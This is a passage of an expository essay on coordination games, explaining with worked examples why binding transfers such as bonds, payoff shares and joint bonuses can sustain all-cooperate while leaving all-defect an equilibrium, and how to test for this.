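# Coordination games with payoff-linked transfers: why all-defect can remain an equilibrium beside all-cooperate, and what can be done about it

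## Games in which cooperating pays only if others cooperate

In a coordination game, each player does best by matching what the others do. Drivers, for example, are safest on the side of the road that everyone else uses, and it hardly matters which side that is. In many other coordination games, one matching outcome is better for everybody, but people can still get stuck in the worse one.

Groups sometimes create such a game by accident when they promise each other money to fix a situation in which everyone would rather leave the work to someone else. A payoff-linked transfer is a binding payment, between players or from an outsider, whose size depends on the players' actions or payoffs. Such transfers often ensure that nobody wants to stop cooperating once everyone does, but they don't necessarily give anyone a reason to start when nobody else is cooperating.

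### One table, two games

Suppose two neighbours own adjoining wet fields, and a ditch across both would drain them. Each decides whether to dig their half without knowing the other's choice. Digging is *cooperating*, the action that helps the group if enough others take it. Staying at home is *defecting*, the safe or selfish alternative. The table shows one neighbour's payoffs, which are what each outcome is worth to them after subtracting the effort of any digging. The other neighbour's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

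| Your payoff | Neighbour digs | Neighbour stays home |
|---|---|---|
| You dig | 3 (R) | 0 (S) |
| You stay home | 4 (T) | 2 (P) |

Your best response is the action with the highest payoff given what the neighbour does. If the neighbour digs, your payoff is 4 from staying home and 3 from digging, since the neighbour's half of the ditch already takes some water off your land. If the neighbour stays home, your payoff is 2 from staying home and 0 from digging. Staying home is the best response in both cases, so it is a dominant action.

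*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) provides the standard test for where such a game can settle. It defines an equilibrium as a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If no player randomises, this is a pure Nash equilibrium. We can find these by checking, for each outcome, whether any player would gain by changing only their own action. When both neighbours dig, either could go from 3 to 4 by stopping. When only one digs, the digger could go from 0 to 2 by stopping. When neither digs, a neighbour who started alone would fall from 2 to 0, so this is the only pure Nash equilibrium. It is a *strict* equilibrium because anyone who changed their action alone would lose. If they could break even, it would be a weak one.

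Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is all-defect, though both players would prefer all-cooperate. Nothing else can be an equilibrium because, as Nash noted, no equilibrium in any game can include an action that does worse than another whatever the other players do.

If half a ditch drains nothing, staying home while the neighbour digs is worth 2 instead of 4. All-cooperate is then a strict equilibrium, because a neighbour who stops digging while the other continues falls from 3 to 2. But all-defect remains a strict equilibrium too, because the right-hand column of the table is unchanged and a neighbour who digs alone still falls from 2 to 0.

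This second game is a stag hunt. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all keep their posts to catch a deer, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs of 4 for a share of the deer, 3 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for hunting deer alone. He also finds the game in David Hume's example of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow, each knowing that the whole project will be abandoned if he doesn't do his part. Hume thought two people could manage this but a thousand could not.

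A small change in circumstances can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Skyrms's later lecture *Evolution and the Social Contract* (2007) gives the example of two men in a rowing boat. If they sit side by side with one oar each, they are in a stag hunt, because one man rowing alone sends the boat in circles. If they sit one behind the other with a full set of oars each, are tired, and have no strong reason to reach the far shore, each prefers not to row whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a hot dinner is waiting on the far shore, each prefers to row whatever the other does, so cooperation is dominant and there is no problem to solve.

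The stag hunt has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. With the ditch payoffs, each digs with probability two thirds, which leaves the other indifferent between digging and not. It is reasonable to set this equilibrium aside, because Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, cite a result by Echenique and Edlin that, in the family of games that includes the stag hunt, such equilibria are unstable under a broad class of learning processes.

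### Why both extremes can hold

In a game with n > 2 players, let g(k) be what a player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when k of the others cooperate. All-defect is a strict equilibrium if g(0) is negative, because a lone cooperator would lose. All-cooperate is a strict equilibrium if g(n−1) is positive, because a lone defector would lose. Both conditions can hold in the same game. If everyone then expects all the others to cooperate, or everyone expects none of them to, each player has a reason to act as expected.

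This pattern usually arises because g(k) rises with k. Economists then call the players' actions strategic complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, trace the term to a 1985 paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. Milgrom and Roberts's examples include technical standards, which are often more worth adopting when more manufacturers have adopted them, and bank runs, where each withdrawal can give the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw.

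If the players are alike and the gain from cooperating, g, rises with every additional cooperator, only all-defect and all-cooperate can be equilibria. In any other outcome, with j cooperators, each cooperator sees j−1 others cooperating and keeps cooperating only if g(j−1) is not negative. Each defector sees j others cooperating and keeps defecting only if g(j) is not positive. Since g(j) is larger than g(j−1), the two conditions cannot both hold, so at least one player wants to switch. The critical mass, which lies between the two extremes, is the smallest number of other cooperators at which cooperating pays.

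Strategic complementarity alone does not make all-cooperate an equilibrium. In the first version of the ditch game, the gain from digging rises from −2 when the neighbour stays home to −1 when the neighbour digs. The actions are complements, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because the gain is always negative. In the second version, the gain rises from −2 to +1, so digging pays if the neighbour digs. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, prove a corresponding result for players who choose effort on a continuous scale. Complementarity is necessary for several symmetric equilibria but not sufficient. A player's best effort must also rise at least one-for-one with everyone else's somewhere along the scale.

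*Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* models n players who each decide whether to help lift a heavy weight. Helping costs c, success is worth b, and the chance of success grows with the number of helpers. All-defect is an equilibrium if the first helper raises that chance by no more than c/b, and all-cooperate is an equilibrium if the last helper raises it by at least c/b. For example, if helping costs 1 and success is worth 4, c/b is 25 percentage points. If the first helper adds 5 points and the last adds 40, all-defect and all-cooperate are both equilibria.

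Real cases tend to mix the two games. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* opens with a 1969 Newsweek report on why ice-hockey players would not take up helmets by individual choice. Some thought that a helmet put them at a disadvantage, and others feared ridicule. Ridicule presumably fades as more players wear helmets, since fewer bareheaded players are left to laugh, and to that extent wearing one is a strategic complement. The disadvantage on the ice does not fade in the same way, because a player would be tempted to take off their helmet while everyone else kept theirs on. Which game the players are in depends on which worry is larger, and one probably can't tell by watching them, because both games are consistent with nobody wearing a helmet.

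### What "stable" means here

An equilibrium is stable only in the sense that no player gains by changing only their own choice. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe this as passing an announcement test, in which all the players announce their choices at the same time and none wants to reconsider.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when all the players would gain from changing course together but none has a reason to do it alone. Vives and Vravosinos explain that in games with strategic complements, if each player also benefits when others take a higher action, the highest equilibrium is the best one for every player and the lowest is the worst. So if all-defect is an equilibrium of such a game, no other equilibrium is worse for any player.

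Passing the test doesn't make an outcome likely either. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood devised the prisoner's dilemma as an experiment, run at the Rand Corporation in January 1950, to show that Nash's equilibrium need not predict behaviour well. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and many later ones often cooperated to some degree, although cooperation was hard to maintain. A stag hunt adds the difficulty of having two equilibria to choose between. Milgrom and Roberts show that in games with strategic complements, every outcome allowed by the main theories of rational play and gradual adjustment lies between the lowest and highest equilibria. All-defect and all-cooperate are the extremes of the whole range, so in a stag hunt these bounds don't rule out any outcome.

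The test covers only changes made by one neighbour at a time. If both neighbours put down their newspapers and start digging together, each one's payoff rises from 2 to 3 in either version of the game. In the prisoner's dilemma each then wants to stop, whereas in the stag hunt both are content to keep digging. That willingness to continue is a real improvement, and a well-meant transfer usually achieves it.

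### Three kinds of transfer, and the puzzle

A *reward for cooperating* is a fixed amount that a player receives if they cooperate. One example is an escrowed performance bond, which a builder deposits with a third party and gets back on finishing the job. A *payoff share* is a fixed fraction of whatever a player earns, as when business partners split their profits. Other payments are due only on *joint success*, such as a team bonus that a firm owes each member only if everybody delivers.

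Because these payments are binding, we can add them to the payoffs and analyze the resulting game like any other. Nash had already suggested this when he remarked that any transferability one wants "can be put into the game itself".

Each kind of transfer can be added to the first ditch game, the prisoner's dilemma. Under the bond, each neighbour deposits 1.5 and forfeits it to the parish if they stay home. Under the share, each neighbour owes the other 40% of their own payoff. Under the bonus, the parish gives each neighbour 2 if both dig.

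| Your payoff when | No transfer | Bond of 1.5 | 40% share | Joint bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both dig | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| only the neighbour digs | 4 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 |
| only you dig | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| neither digs | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Under all three schemes, the payoff in the first row is now higher than in the second, so if both neighbours dig, each would lose by stopping, as the designer intended. But the payoff in the fourth row is still higher than in the third in every column, so if both stay home, each would lose by starting to dig. The schemes have turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which all-cooperate and all-defect are both strict equilibria. The bond also makes the neighbours worse off if both stay home, leaving them with 0.5 each instead of 2.

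A transfer large enough to make all-cooperate an equilibrium may leave all-defect an equilibrium as well, and a designer who checks only all-cooperate will miss this. A larger transfer sometimes removes the all-defect equilibrium. In this example, a bond of more than 2 would do so by making digging dominant. A larger joint bonus would not, because a neighbour who digs alone receives none of it.

*Effect of disclosing the relation between effort and unit reliability* reports a system-reliability experiment with this structure. Two workers each decide how many of 20 tokens to spend on keeping their own unit running. When the system needs both units, the workers are paid only if neither fails, and the equilibria are six tokens each and zero tokens each. When one working unit is enough, zero tokens each is not an equilibrium, because a worker who expects the other to spend nothing has good reason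 to spend.

In one of Nash's examples, two players get 1 each if both choose the first action and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a joint bonus with no deduction for effort. Both choosing the second action is also an equilibrium, but a weak one, because either player could switch without loss. Nash labelled it an example of instability. If choosing the first action reduces a player's payoff by any amount, however small, the bad equilibrium becomes strict.

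Sharing the proceeds equally does not always rule out bad equilibria either. Cooper and John discuss a model by John Bryant in which output per head equals the lowest effort anyone puts in. Everyone receives the same amount, yet every common level of effort from zero up to the efficient one is an equilibrium, because anyone who works harder than the others wastes the extra effort.

Repetition, like money, can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where all-defect is still an equilibrium. Skyrms gives an example with the same payoffs as the ditch game, except that S is 1 instead of 0, and a 60% chance of another round after each one. He compares always defecting with a retaliating strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and never afterwards. Two retaliators expect 7.5 each over the whole game, and one who switched to always defecting would expect only 7. But two constant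 defectors expect 5 each, and one who switched to retaliating would expect only 4. Much of the research on social dilemmas, as Holt and Roth describe it, looks for institutions that turn prisoner's dilemmas into games where cooperation is sustainable as an equilibrium. Achieving that doesn't rule out all-defect as another equilibrium.

Anyone designing or judging a transfer scheme therefore needs to do more than check that cooperation, once established, will last. They need to add the transfer to the payoffs, find every equilibrium, and see whether all-defect is one of them. If it is, they need to predict which equilibrium people will play, and change the scheme if that equilibrium is bad.

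## How to add a transfer to the payoffs and find every equilibrium

You can find the pure equilibria of a game with two players and two actions each by first writing down each player's payoff after transfers in each of the four outcomes. You then check the outcomes as in the ditch game, comparing each player's payoffs from cooperating and defecting, first if the other player cooperates and then if they defect.

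*Transformations of normal form games by preplay offers for payments among players* (2012) includes an example of a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0. Player 1 makes a binding offer to pay player 2 two units if player 2 cooperates. This moves 2 units from player 1 to player 2 in both outcomes where player 2 cooperates and leaves the other two outcomes unchanged. Player 2 can then make the same offer to player 1.

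| Payoffs (player 1, player 2) when | No offers | Player 1 offers 2 | Both offer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 4, 4 |
| only player 1 cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 2, 3 |
| only player 2 cooperates | 5, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| neither cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

With only the first offer in place, player 2 does better by cooperating whatever player 1 does (6 against 5, and 2 against 1), while player 1 still does better by defecting (3 against 2, and 1 against 0). In the only equilibrium, player 2 cooperates and player 1 defects. With both offers in place, cooperating is dominant for both players. The two payments then cancel, so each player gets 4, the same as for all-cooperate in the original game.

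Player 1's own offer doesn't affect player 1's choice, because player 1 pays the same 2 units whether they cooperate or defect. When looking for equilibria, we can therefore ignore a payment that depends only on the other player's action when comparing the payer's options, although it still affects how much each player ends up with.

This shortcut fails if a payment also depends on what its recipient does. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) gives a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the others do. The players agree that anyone who defects will pay 2 to the others, and that if exactly two defect, those two pay each other and the lone cooperator gets nothing. The fine of 2 exceeds the gain from defecting, so all-cooperate is an equilibrium. All-defect is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperating saves their own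 fine of 2 but loses the 2 they were receiving and the 1 they gained by defecting, and so ends up 1 worse off. If each defector paid a fixed recipient no matter what that recipient did, a player who left all-defect would keep receiving 2 and would gain 1 by switching.

Dubey and Sahi (2024) show in *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games* that if payments can depend on the whole outcome and can be large enough, a contract can make any combination of pure strategies an equilibrium by taking a large payment from any player who deviates. One contract can do this for several outcomes at once, provided that no two of them differ in only one player's action. All-cooperate and all-defect differ in every player's action, so the same contract can make both of them equilibria.

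### Greed, fear and a fixed reward

Suppose each player who cooperates receives a reward H. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth R + H and defecting is worth T, so a cooperator has no reason to switch if H is at least T − R. We call T − R the player's *greed*, which is what they gain without the reward by defecting when the other cooperates. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth S + H and defecting is worth P, so a defector has no reason to switch if H is at most P − S. We call P − S the player's *fear*, which is what they lose without the reward by cooperating when the other defects.

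All-cooperate is therefore an equilibrium if H is at least greed for each player, and all-defect is an equilibrium if H is at most fear for each player. When the players are alike, H can fall in three ranges.

| Size of the reward | If fear exceeds greed | If greed exceeds fear |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both | only all-defect | only all-defect |
| Between the two | all-cooperate and all-defect | one player cooperates and the other defects (two equilibria) |
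| Larger than both | only all-cooperate | only all-cooperate |

In the first ditch game (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0), greed is 1 and fear is 2. A bond that a player forfeits by staying home changes the comparisons just as a reward for digging does. The bond of 1.5 was between greed and fear, so both equilibria existed. In the example with binding offers, greed and fear are both 1, so a reward large enough to sustain all-cooperate also removes all-defect, unless the reward is exactly 1.

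*The Shared Reward Dilemma* (Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues, 2007) names three games that a fixed reward can produce from a prisoner's dilemma. They are the stag hunt; Harmony, in which cooperating is dominant; and Snowdrift, which arises in the middle range when greed exceeds fear. The name Snowdrift suggests two drivers stuck behind the same snowdrift, each of whom would rather the other shovelled but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck.

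In the middle range there is also an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Each cooperates with probability (fear − H) / (fear − greed), which is one half for the ditch game with the bond of 1.5. When fear exceeds greed, this probability falls as the reward rises. Cuesta and colleagues found the same pattern in a related scheme and called it counterintuitive. It makes more sense if the probability is read as a break-even point. A player does better by cooperating only if the other player is more likely than this to cooperate, and a larger reward lowers this threshold. The threshold matters for predicting which of the two pure equilibria people will play, which a later section discusses.

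The conditions are not symmetrical when the players differ. All-cooperate requires every player's reward to cover their own greed, whereas all-defect disappears as soon as a single player's reward exceeds that player's fear. Fligler's two-player example has these payoffs:

| | T | R | P | S | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

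Player 2 must offer player 1 more than 2 for cooperating, and player 1 must offer player 2 more than 4. Since each player's greed is larger than their fear, these offers also remove all-defect as an equilibrium. Smaller offers can leave the players in Snowdrift. For example, if player 1 offers 2 and player 2 offers 1.5, there are two pure equilibria, each with only one player cooperating. If player 1 cooperates, player 1 gets 3.5 and player 2 gets 7.5. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 3. Both players do better in either equilibrium than with the original 3 and 2, but each prefers the one in which the other cooperates.

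The example also shows that the payments that dropped out of the comparisons still affect each player's final payoff. If player 2 offers 3 and player 1 offers slightly more than 4, both cooperate, and player 1 ends up with slightly less than 6, compared with 7 from all-cooperate without transfers. Whether players would agree to such terms is a separate problem, which comes up again when they set the transfers themselves.

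Fligler prefers what he calls losing contracts, under which a defector gives up some money and nobody receives it. In his opening example, T = 11, R = 10, P = 6 and S = 1, so greed is 1 and fear is 5, and a fine of 6 makes cooperating dominant. He proves that, for any number of players, all-cooperate is the only equilibrium if the fine for each alternative action exceeds the most a player could gain by taking it instead of cooperating, over all combinations of the others' actions. Considering only the temptation to leave all-cooperate could lead to a fine that is too small. A fine of 3, for example, exceeds greed but not fear, so both equilibria would exist, and players who both defected would get 3 each instead of 6.

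The size of a reward can vary with the outcome. Cuesta and colleagues mainly study a fixed pot of money that an outsider splits equally among whoever cooperates. With two players, a lone cooperator gets the whole pot, while two cooperators get half each. All-cooperate is an equilibrium if half the pot is at least greed, and all-defect is an equilibrium if the whole pot is at most fear. Both can be equilibria at once only if fear is at least twice greed.

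This makes the pot cheaper than separate rewards in the first ditch game, where fear is exactly twice greed. Any pot larger than 2 makes digging dominant. A pot of 2.2 gives a lone digger 2.2, against 2 for staying home, and two diggers 4.1 each, against 4 for stopping. The outsider pays 2.2 in either case. Equal separate rewards would have to exceed 2 each to remove all-defect, so the outsider would pay more than 4 when both neighbours dig. By contrast, the joint bonus from the previous section pays a lone cooperator nothing.

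### A share of each other's payoffs

Suppose the two players have the same payoffs and each gives the other a share t of whatever they earn. If both cooperate, they swap equal amounts and each still has R. If both defect, each still has P. If only one cooperates, the cooperator ends up with (1 − t)S + tT and the defector with (1 − t)T + tS.

All-cooperate is an equilibrium if R is at least (1 − t)T + tS. Rearranging this gives

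t ≥ (T − R) / (T − S).

All-defect is an equilibrium if P is at least (1 − t)S + tT, which gives

t ≤ (P − S) / (T − S).

The numerators are again greed and fear, and the denominator is the gap between what the defector and the cooperator earn when they choose differently. When they do, sharing moves a net t(T − S) from the defector to the cooperator. So for players with the same payoffs, sharing t has the same effect as each promising the other a reward of t(T − S) for cooperating. In the ditch game, for instance, the 40% share was worth 1.6 to a lone digger. If the players' payoffs differ, the effects differ too, because sharing then also moves money when both take the same action.

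In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, greed is 1, fear is 2 and T − S is 6. All-cooperate is therefore an equilibrium for shares of at least 1/6, and all-defect for shares of at most 1/3.

| Your payoff when | No sharing | t = 1/4 | t = 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| only the other player cooperates | 6 | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| only you cooperate | 0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
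| neither cooperates | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With a transfer of one quarter, a player's payoff falls from 5 to 4.5 if they alone leave all-cooperate, and from 2 to 1.5 if they alone leave all-defect, so both equilibria are strict. With a transfer of two fifths, leaving all-defect raises a player's payoff from 2 to 2.4, and cooperating is dominant.

At exactly one third, a lone cooperator breaks even, so all-defect survives as a weak equilibrium. A designer should therefore choose a transfer slightly beyond the threshold. Dubey and Sahi give an example from a version of the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop. Without a transfer, the only equilibrium outcome is to stop at once with nothing, although continuing to the end would give them 10 dollars each. If player 1 promises player 2 exactly 1 dollar at the end, continuing to the end becomes an equilibrium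 outcome, but stopping at once remains one. Both are subgame-perfect, meaning that play is also an equilibrium from every later stage onward. If the promise is slightly more than 1 dollar, continuing to the end is the only subgame-perfect outcome.

All these formulas assume that the players share everything that counts towards their payoffs, but a contract can usually divide money and not effort. If two neighbours agree to share their harvests but not the labour of digging, the transfer is different, and its net payoffs have to be calculated separately.

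### When an equal split isn't enough

Players who split everything equally have identical interests but, as in Bryant's model, they can still be stuck in a bad equilibrium.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0. Greed is 1, fear is 3 and T − S is 5, so a share of 1/5 is enough to make all-cooperate an equilibrium. Under an equal split, each player gets 4 when both cooperate, 2.5 when only one does, and 3 when neither does. All-defect is still an equilibrium, because a player who leaves it falls from 3 to 2.5. Cooperating alone lowers the total from 6 to 5, and the player who does so bears half of that loss.

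The same reasoning applies to any number of players. When n players split the total equally, each receives 1/n of it, so a player who switches gains if the total rises and loses if it falls. Under equal sharing, all-defect therefore remains an equilibrium exactly when no single switch to cooperation raises the total. With two identical players, this condition is S + T ≤ 2P.

The first ditch game lies on this boundary. A lone digger leaves the total at 4, since their own payoff falls by 2 and the neighbour's rises by 2. If the neighbours split everything equally, a lone digger neither gains nor loses, so all-defect is a weak equilibrium. In the game with T = 6, a lone cooperator raises the total from 4 to 6, so a share well below one half was enough to remove all-defect.

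Players can also share more than half of their payoffs. In the game with T = 5, all-defect stops being an equilibrium if each player gives away more than three fifths of their payoff. At 70%, a lone cooperator receives 3.5 from the defector, which is more than the 3 each player gets when both defect. But each player's income then depends mostly on what the other earns, and few people seem likely to agree to that. A reward or fine tied directly to the action seems more natural in such a game.

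### How much players can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) used payoff sharing to measure how hard it is to get players to cooperate. In their reward exchange, each of n players keeps a proportion s of their payoff and divides the rest equally among the others. The *symmetrical self-interest level* of a game is the largest s at which cooperating is dominant for every player. A high level means that a small amount of sharing is enough to make cooperation dominant.

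For two identical players who each keep a share s of their own payoff, the share they give away is t = 1 − s. To make cooperating dominant, t has to reach both the greed and fear thresholds from the sharing formulas, so the most they can keep is 1 minus the larger threshold. The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Greed and fear are both 1 and T − S is 4, so both thresholds are 1/4 and the players can keep 3/4. At exactly 3/4, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, regardless of their own choice. Both players are therefore indifferent and all four outcomes are weak equilibria, so in practice they would need to keep a little less.

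Willis and colleagues find a level of 2/3 both for a stag hunt with payoffs R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and for a game of Chicken with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1 and P = 0 (the same ordering as Snowdrift). Sharing has to overcome fear in the stag hunt and greed in Chicken. A designer who is worried about all-defect needs to know which of these is the obstacle, and can't tell from the level alone.

Sharing always works in the games they study, because of how they define a social dilemma. Their definition has three parts:

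- each player's switch from defecting to cooperating raises the total, whatever the others do;
- each player would gain by defecting in at least one situation;
- every player prefers all-cooperate to all-defect.

Their later summary, *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer* (2025), points out that an equal split makes cooperating dominant when the first part holds. The prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0 fails the first part, since a lone cooperator lowers the total, so it is outside their definition and their guarantee doesn't apply. This condition is the first thing to check before relying on payoff sharing. It is quite demanding, because it rules out any project that needs several contributors before it produces anything.

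Willis and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that games without this property mix a social dilemma with a coordination problem. Their example is a three-player game called Too Many Cooks in Prison, in which the total payoff is 0, 5, 7 or 6 when zero, one, two or three players cooperate. They compare it to taxpayers whose government wastes the money if everyone pays in full. If each player keeps 3/5 of their payoff and splits the rest between the others, all three outcomes with two cooperators are equilibria, and nothing in the scheme indicates which player should defect. The players can solve this by choosing the defector in advance and using unequal transfers, but then at least one of them can keep no more than 3/11.

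Two three-player prisoner's dilemmas in the same paper show that unequal transfers can also be more efficient in ordinary social dilemmas. In both, a player who defects gains 1. In the symmetrical version, a player who cooperates gives 1.5 to each of the others. In the cyclical version, they give 3 to the next player in a circle and nothing to the third. Under reward exchange, a cooperator in either game loses the fraction s that they would have kept of the 1, and gets back a fraction (1 − s)/2 of the 3 they create for the others. The loss equals the gain at s = 3/5.

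In the cyclical game, however, half of each payment goes to a player whose action doesn't affect the payer. If each player pays only the one whose cooperation benefits them, a share 1 − s of the 3 comes back to the cooperator, and players can keep 3/4. Willis and colleagues call this more flexible measure the *general self-interest level*. It stays at 3/5 in the symmetrical game, where both other players' actions affect the payer equally. In the cyclical game, the gap between the two measures grows with the size of the group. With ten players, reward exchange lets them keep only 1/4 in either game, but players in the cyclical game can still keep 3/4 if each pays only the player whose cooperation benefits them.

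To find the best transfers in less tidy games, Willis and colleagues use a linear program, which maximises a quantity subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares each player keeps and gives to each of the others, which must add up to one for each player. The program maximises the share kept by whichever player keeps least. For every player and every combination of the others' actions, it requires the player's payoff after transfers to be at least as high from cooperating as from defecting. This gives n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ constraints, or 12 for three players and more than a million for 17. On a laptop, solving an example took 0.02 seconds with 8 players and about 86 seconds with 17.

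A designer who only needs all-cooperate to be an equilibrium could keep just the n constraints in which all the other players cooperate. The program would then find the least sharing that achieves this, but all-defect could easily remain an equilibrium too.

The prisoner's dilemmas that Willis and colleagues use may give too favorable an impression of how sharing works. In these games, a player gains the same amount by defecting whatever the others do, so greed equals fear and there is no range in which both equilibria exist. The minimum share that sustains cooperation is therefore almost exactly enough to start it. In a game where fear exceeds greed, gradually raising the share leads through a range where cooperation could last once established, but players who are all defecting have no reason to start cooperating.

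When a game is too complicated to write out, one can look for that range by experiment. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, using software agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, such as one where apples stop regrowing if the agents pick them all. They first trained the agents without sharing, so that they learned to be selfish, and then raised the shared portion of rewards in steps. If agents that start out selfish still end up cooperating, a selfish equilibrium is unlikely to remain. In one of the worlds, the average total reward was 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards, 295 when they kept 33%, and 540 when they kept 29%. It did not improve further when they kept less. These results come from one learning method and five training runs per setting, so they don't prove that no bad equilibrium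 exists.

### Making cooperation dominant, or merely possible

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) add a fraction α of the total payoff to each player's payoff. They define a game's *selfishness level* as the smallest α at which some pure equilibrium gives the highest possible total. This older measure is weaker because it allows other equilibria to remain, and these may have far lower totals.

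To compute the selfishness level, Apt and Schäfer take each way a player could profit by leaving the best outcome and divide the player's gain by the resulting loss to the total. They call this ratio the appeal factor. If there is only one best outcome, the level is the largest appeal factor. For a two-player prisoner's dilemma in which all-cooperate has the highest total, it is (T − R) / (2R − T − S). Apt and Schäfer also show that, with two players, adding a fraction α of the total has the same effect on equilibria as sharing t = α / (1 + 2α). With T = 6, R = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, the level is 1/4, which converts to a share of 1/6, the smallest share at which all-cooperate is an equilibrium.

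The formula for the selfishness level doesn't include P. The level depends on greed but not on fear, as a comparison of four games shows.

| T, R, P, S | Selfishness level | Share that makes all-cooperate an equilibrium | Share above which all-defect disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 6, 5, 2, 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

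The first two rows are the example from Willis and colleagues and the first ditch game. They have the same selfishness level, but removing all-defect takes twice as much sharing in the ditch game. In the last game, no fraction of the total, however large, removes the all-defect equilibrium, because a lone cooperator always reduces the total. Yet this game has a lower selfishness level than the first two, which makes it easier to fix by that measure.

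The selfishness level still helps show whether cooperation can last once it exists. Apt and Schäfer calculate it for an n-player prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and gives 2 to each of the others. The level falls from 1 with two players to 1/17 with ten, because each act of cooperation benefits more people in a larger group. In a public goods game where a central authority doubles all contributions and divides the total equally, the level rises from 1/2 with four players to 4/5 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller part of what they put in.

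The level is infinite for some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons in which each player chooses how much of a shared resource to use. Near the best total use, a player who takes slightly more gains roughly in proportion to the extra amount, while the total payoff falls only with the square of that amount. If the extra amount is small enough, the gain is larger than any given multiple of the loss. So when players can adjust their actions in tiny steps, adding a fraction of the total payoff to each player's own may not make even the best outcome an equilibrium.

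Willis and colleagues object that having a good equilibrium doesn't ensure that people will play it. There may be several equilibria to choose from, and even if there is only one, a player who doubts that the others will play it may not play it either. They therefore insist on dominance, which makes beliefs about the others irrelevant. Dominance requires a larger transfer. In the game with T = 6, the players have to share more than a third of their payoffs instead of a sixth.

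An intermediate aim is to make all-cooperate the only equilibrium without making cooperation dominant for everyone. Fligler notes that in a two-player game this requires only that both players prefer to cooperate when the other does, and that one of them also prefers to cooperate when the other defects. The second player can then predict that the first will cooperate, and so cooperates too. In the first ditch game, a bond of 2.1 for one neighbour and 1.1 for the other would be enough, whereas making cooperation dominant for both requires two bonds of more than 2.

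Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter version of their measure, the smallest α at which *every* equilibrium gives the highest total. They judged it unpromising because it is so often infinite. Their example is the game that Nash used to illustrate instability, which pays the players only if both choose the first action. If both choose the second action, neither can raise the total alone, so adding a fraction of the total to each payoff gives neither a reason to switch. An infinite value may be inconvenient in a measure of how willing people are to cooperate, but it is useful to a designer because it means that no amount of sharing will remove the bad equilibrium, and that the scheme needs a payment that reaches someone who cooperates alone.

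## Testing whether all-defect survives in a larger group

The two-player checks extend to any number of players, as long as the players are alike and care only about how many of the others cooperate. Without transfers, all-defect is an equilibrium if g(0), the gain from cooperating alone, is at most zero. With transfers, all-defect is still an equilibrium if g(0), plus the transfer a lone cooperator would receive, minus the transfer that player would receive if everyone defected, is at most zero. Payments due only in other outcomes don't affect this test, however large they are.

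Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, call the values g(0), g(1) and so on the gain sequence. They study a large population whose members meet in random groups, and in which the more profitable action spreads. A population of defectors is stable if the first non-zero value in the sequence is negative, because a few cooperators would do worse than the defectors. A population of cooperators is stable if the last non-zero value is positive. If the sequence changes sign only once, from negative to positive, cooperation spreads when the share of cooperators is above a single threshold and dies out when it is below.

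Internet engineers use a version of the all-defect test. They call a technology incrementally deployable if its early adopters benefit, which amounts to g(0) being positive. *On incremental deployability* (Avramopoulos, 2018) suggests that new designs for the Internet's core protocols have mostly lacked this property. That would explain why the core has changed little despite repeated attempts, while wireless links and applications have changed quickly.

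### A five-player project

Suppose five players each decide whether to join a project. A player who joins loses 5 and gains 2 for each other player who joins. A player who stays out gets 0 whatever the others do.

| Other players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cooperating, g(k) | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

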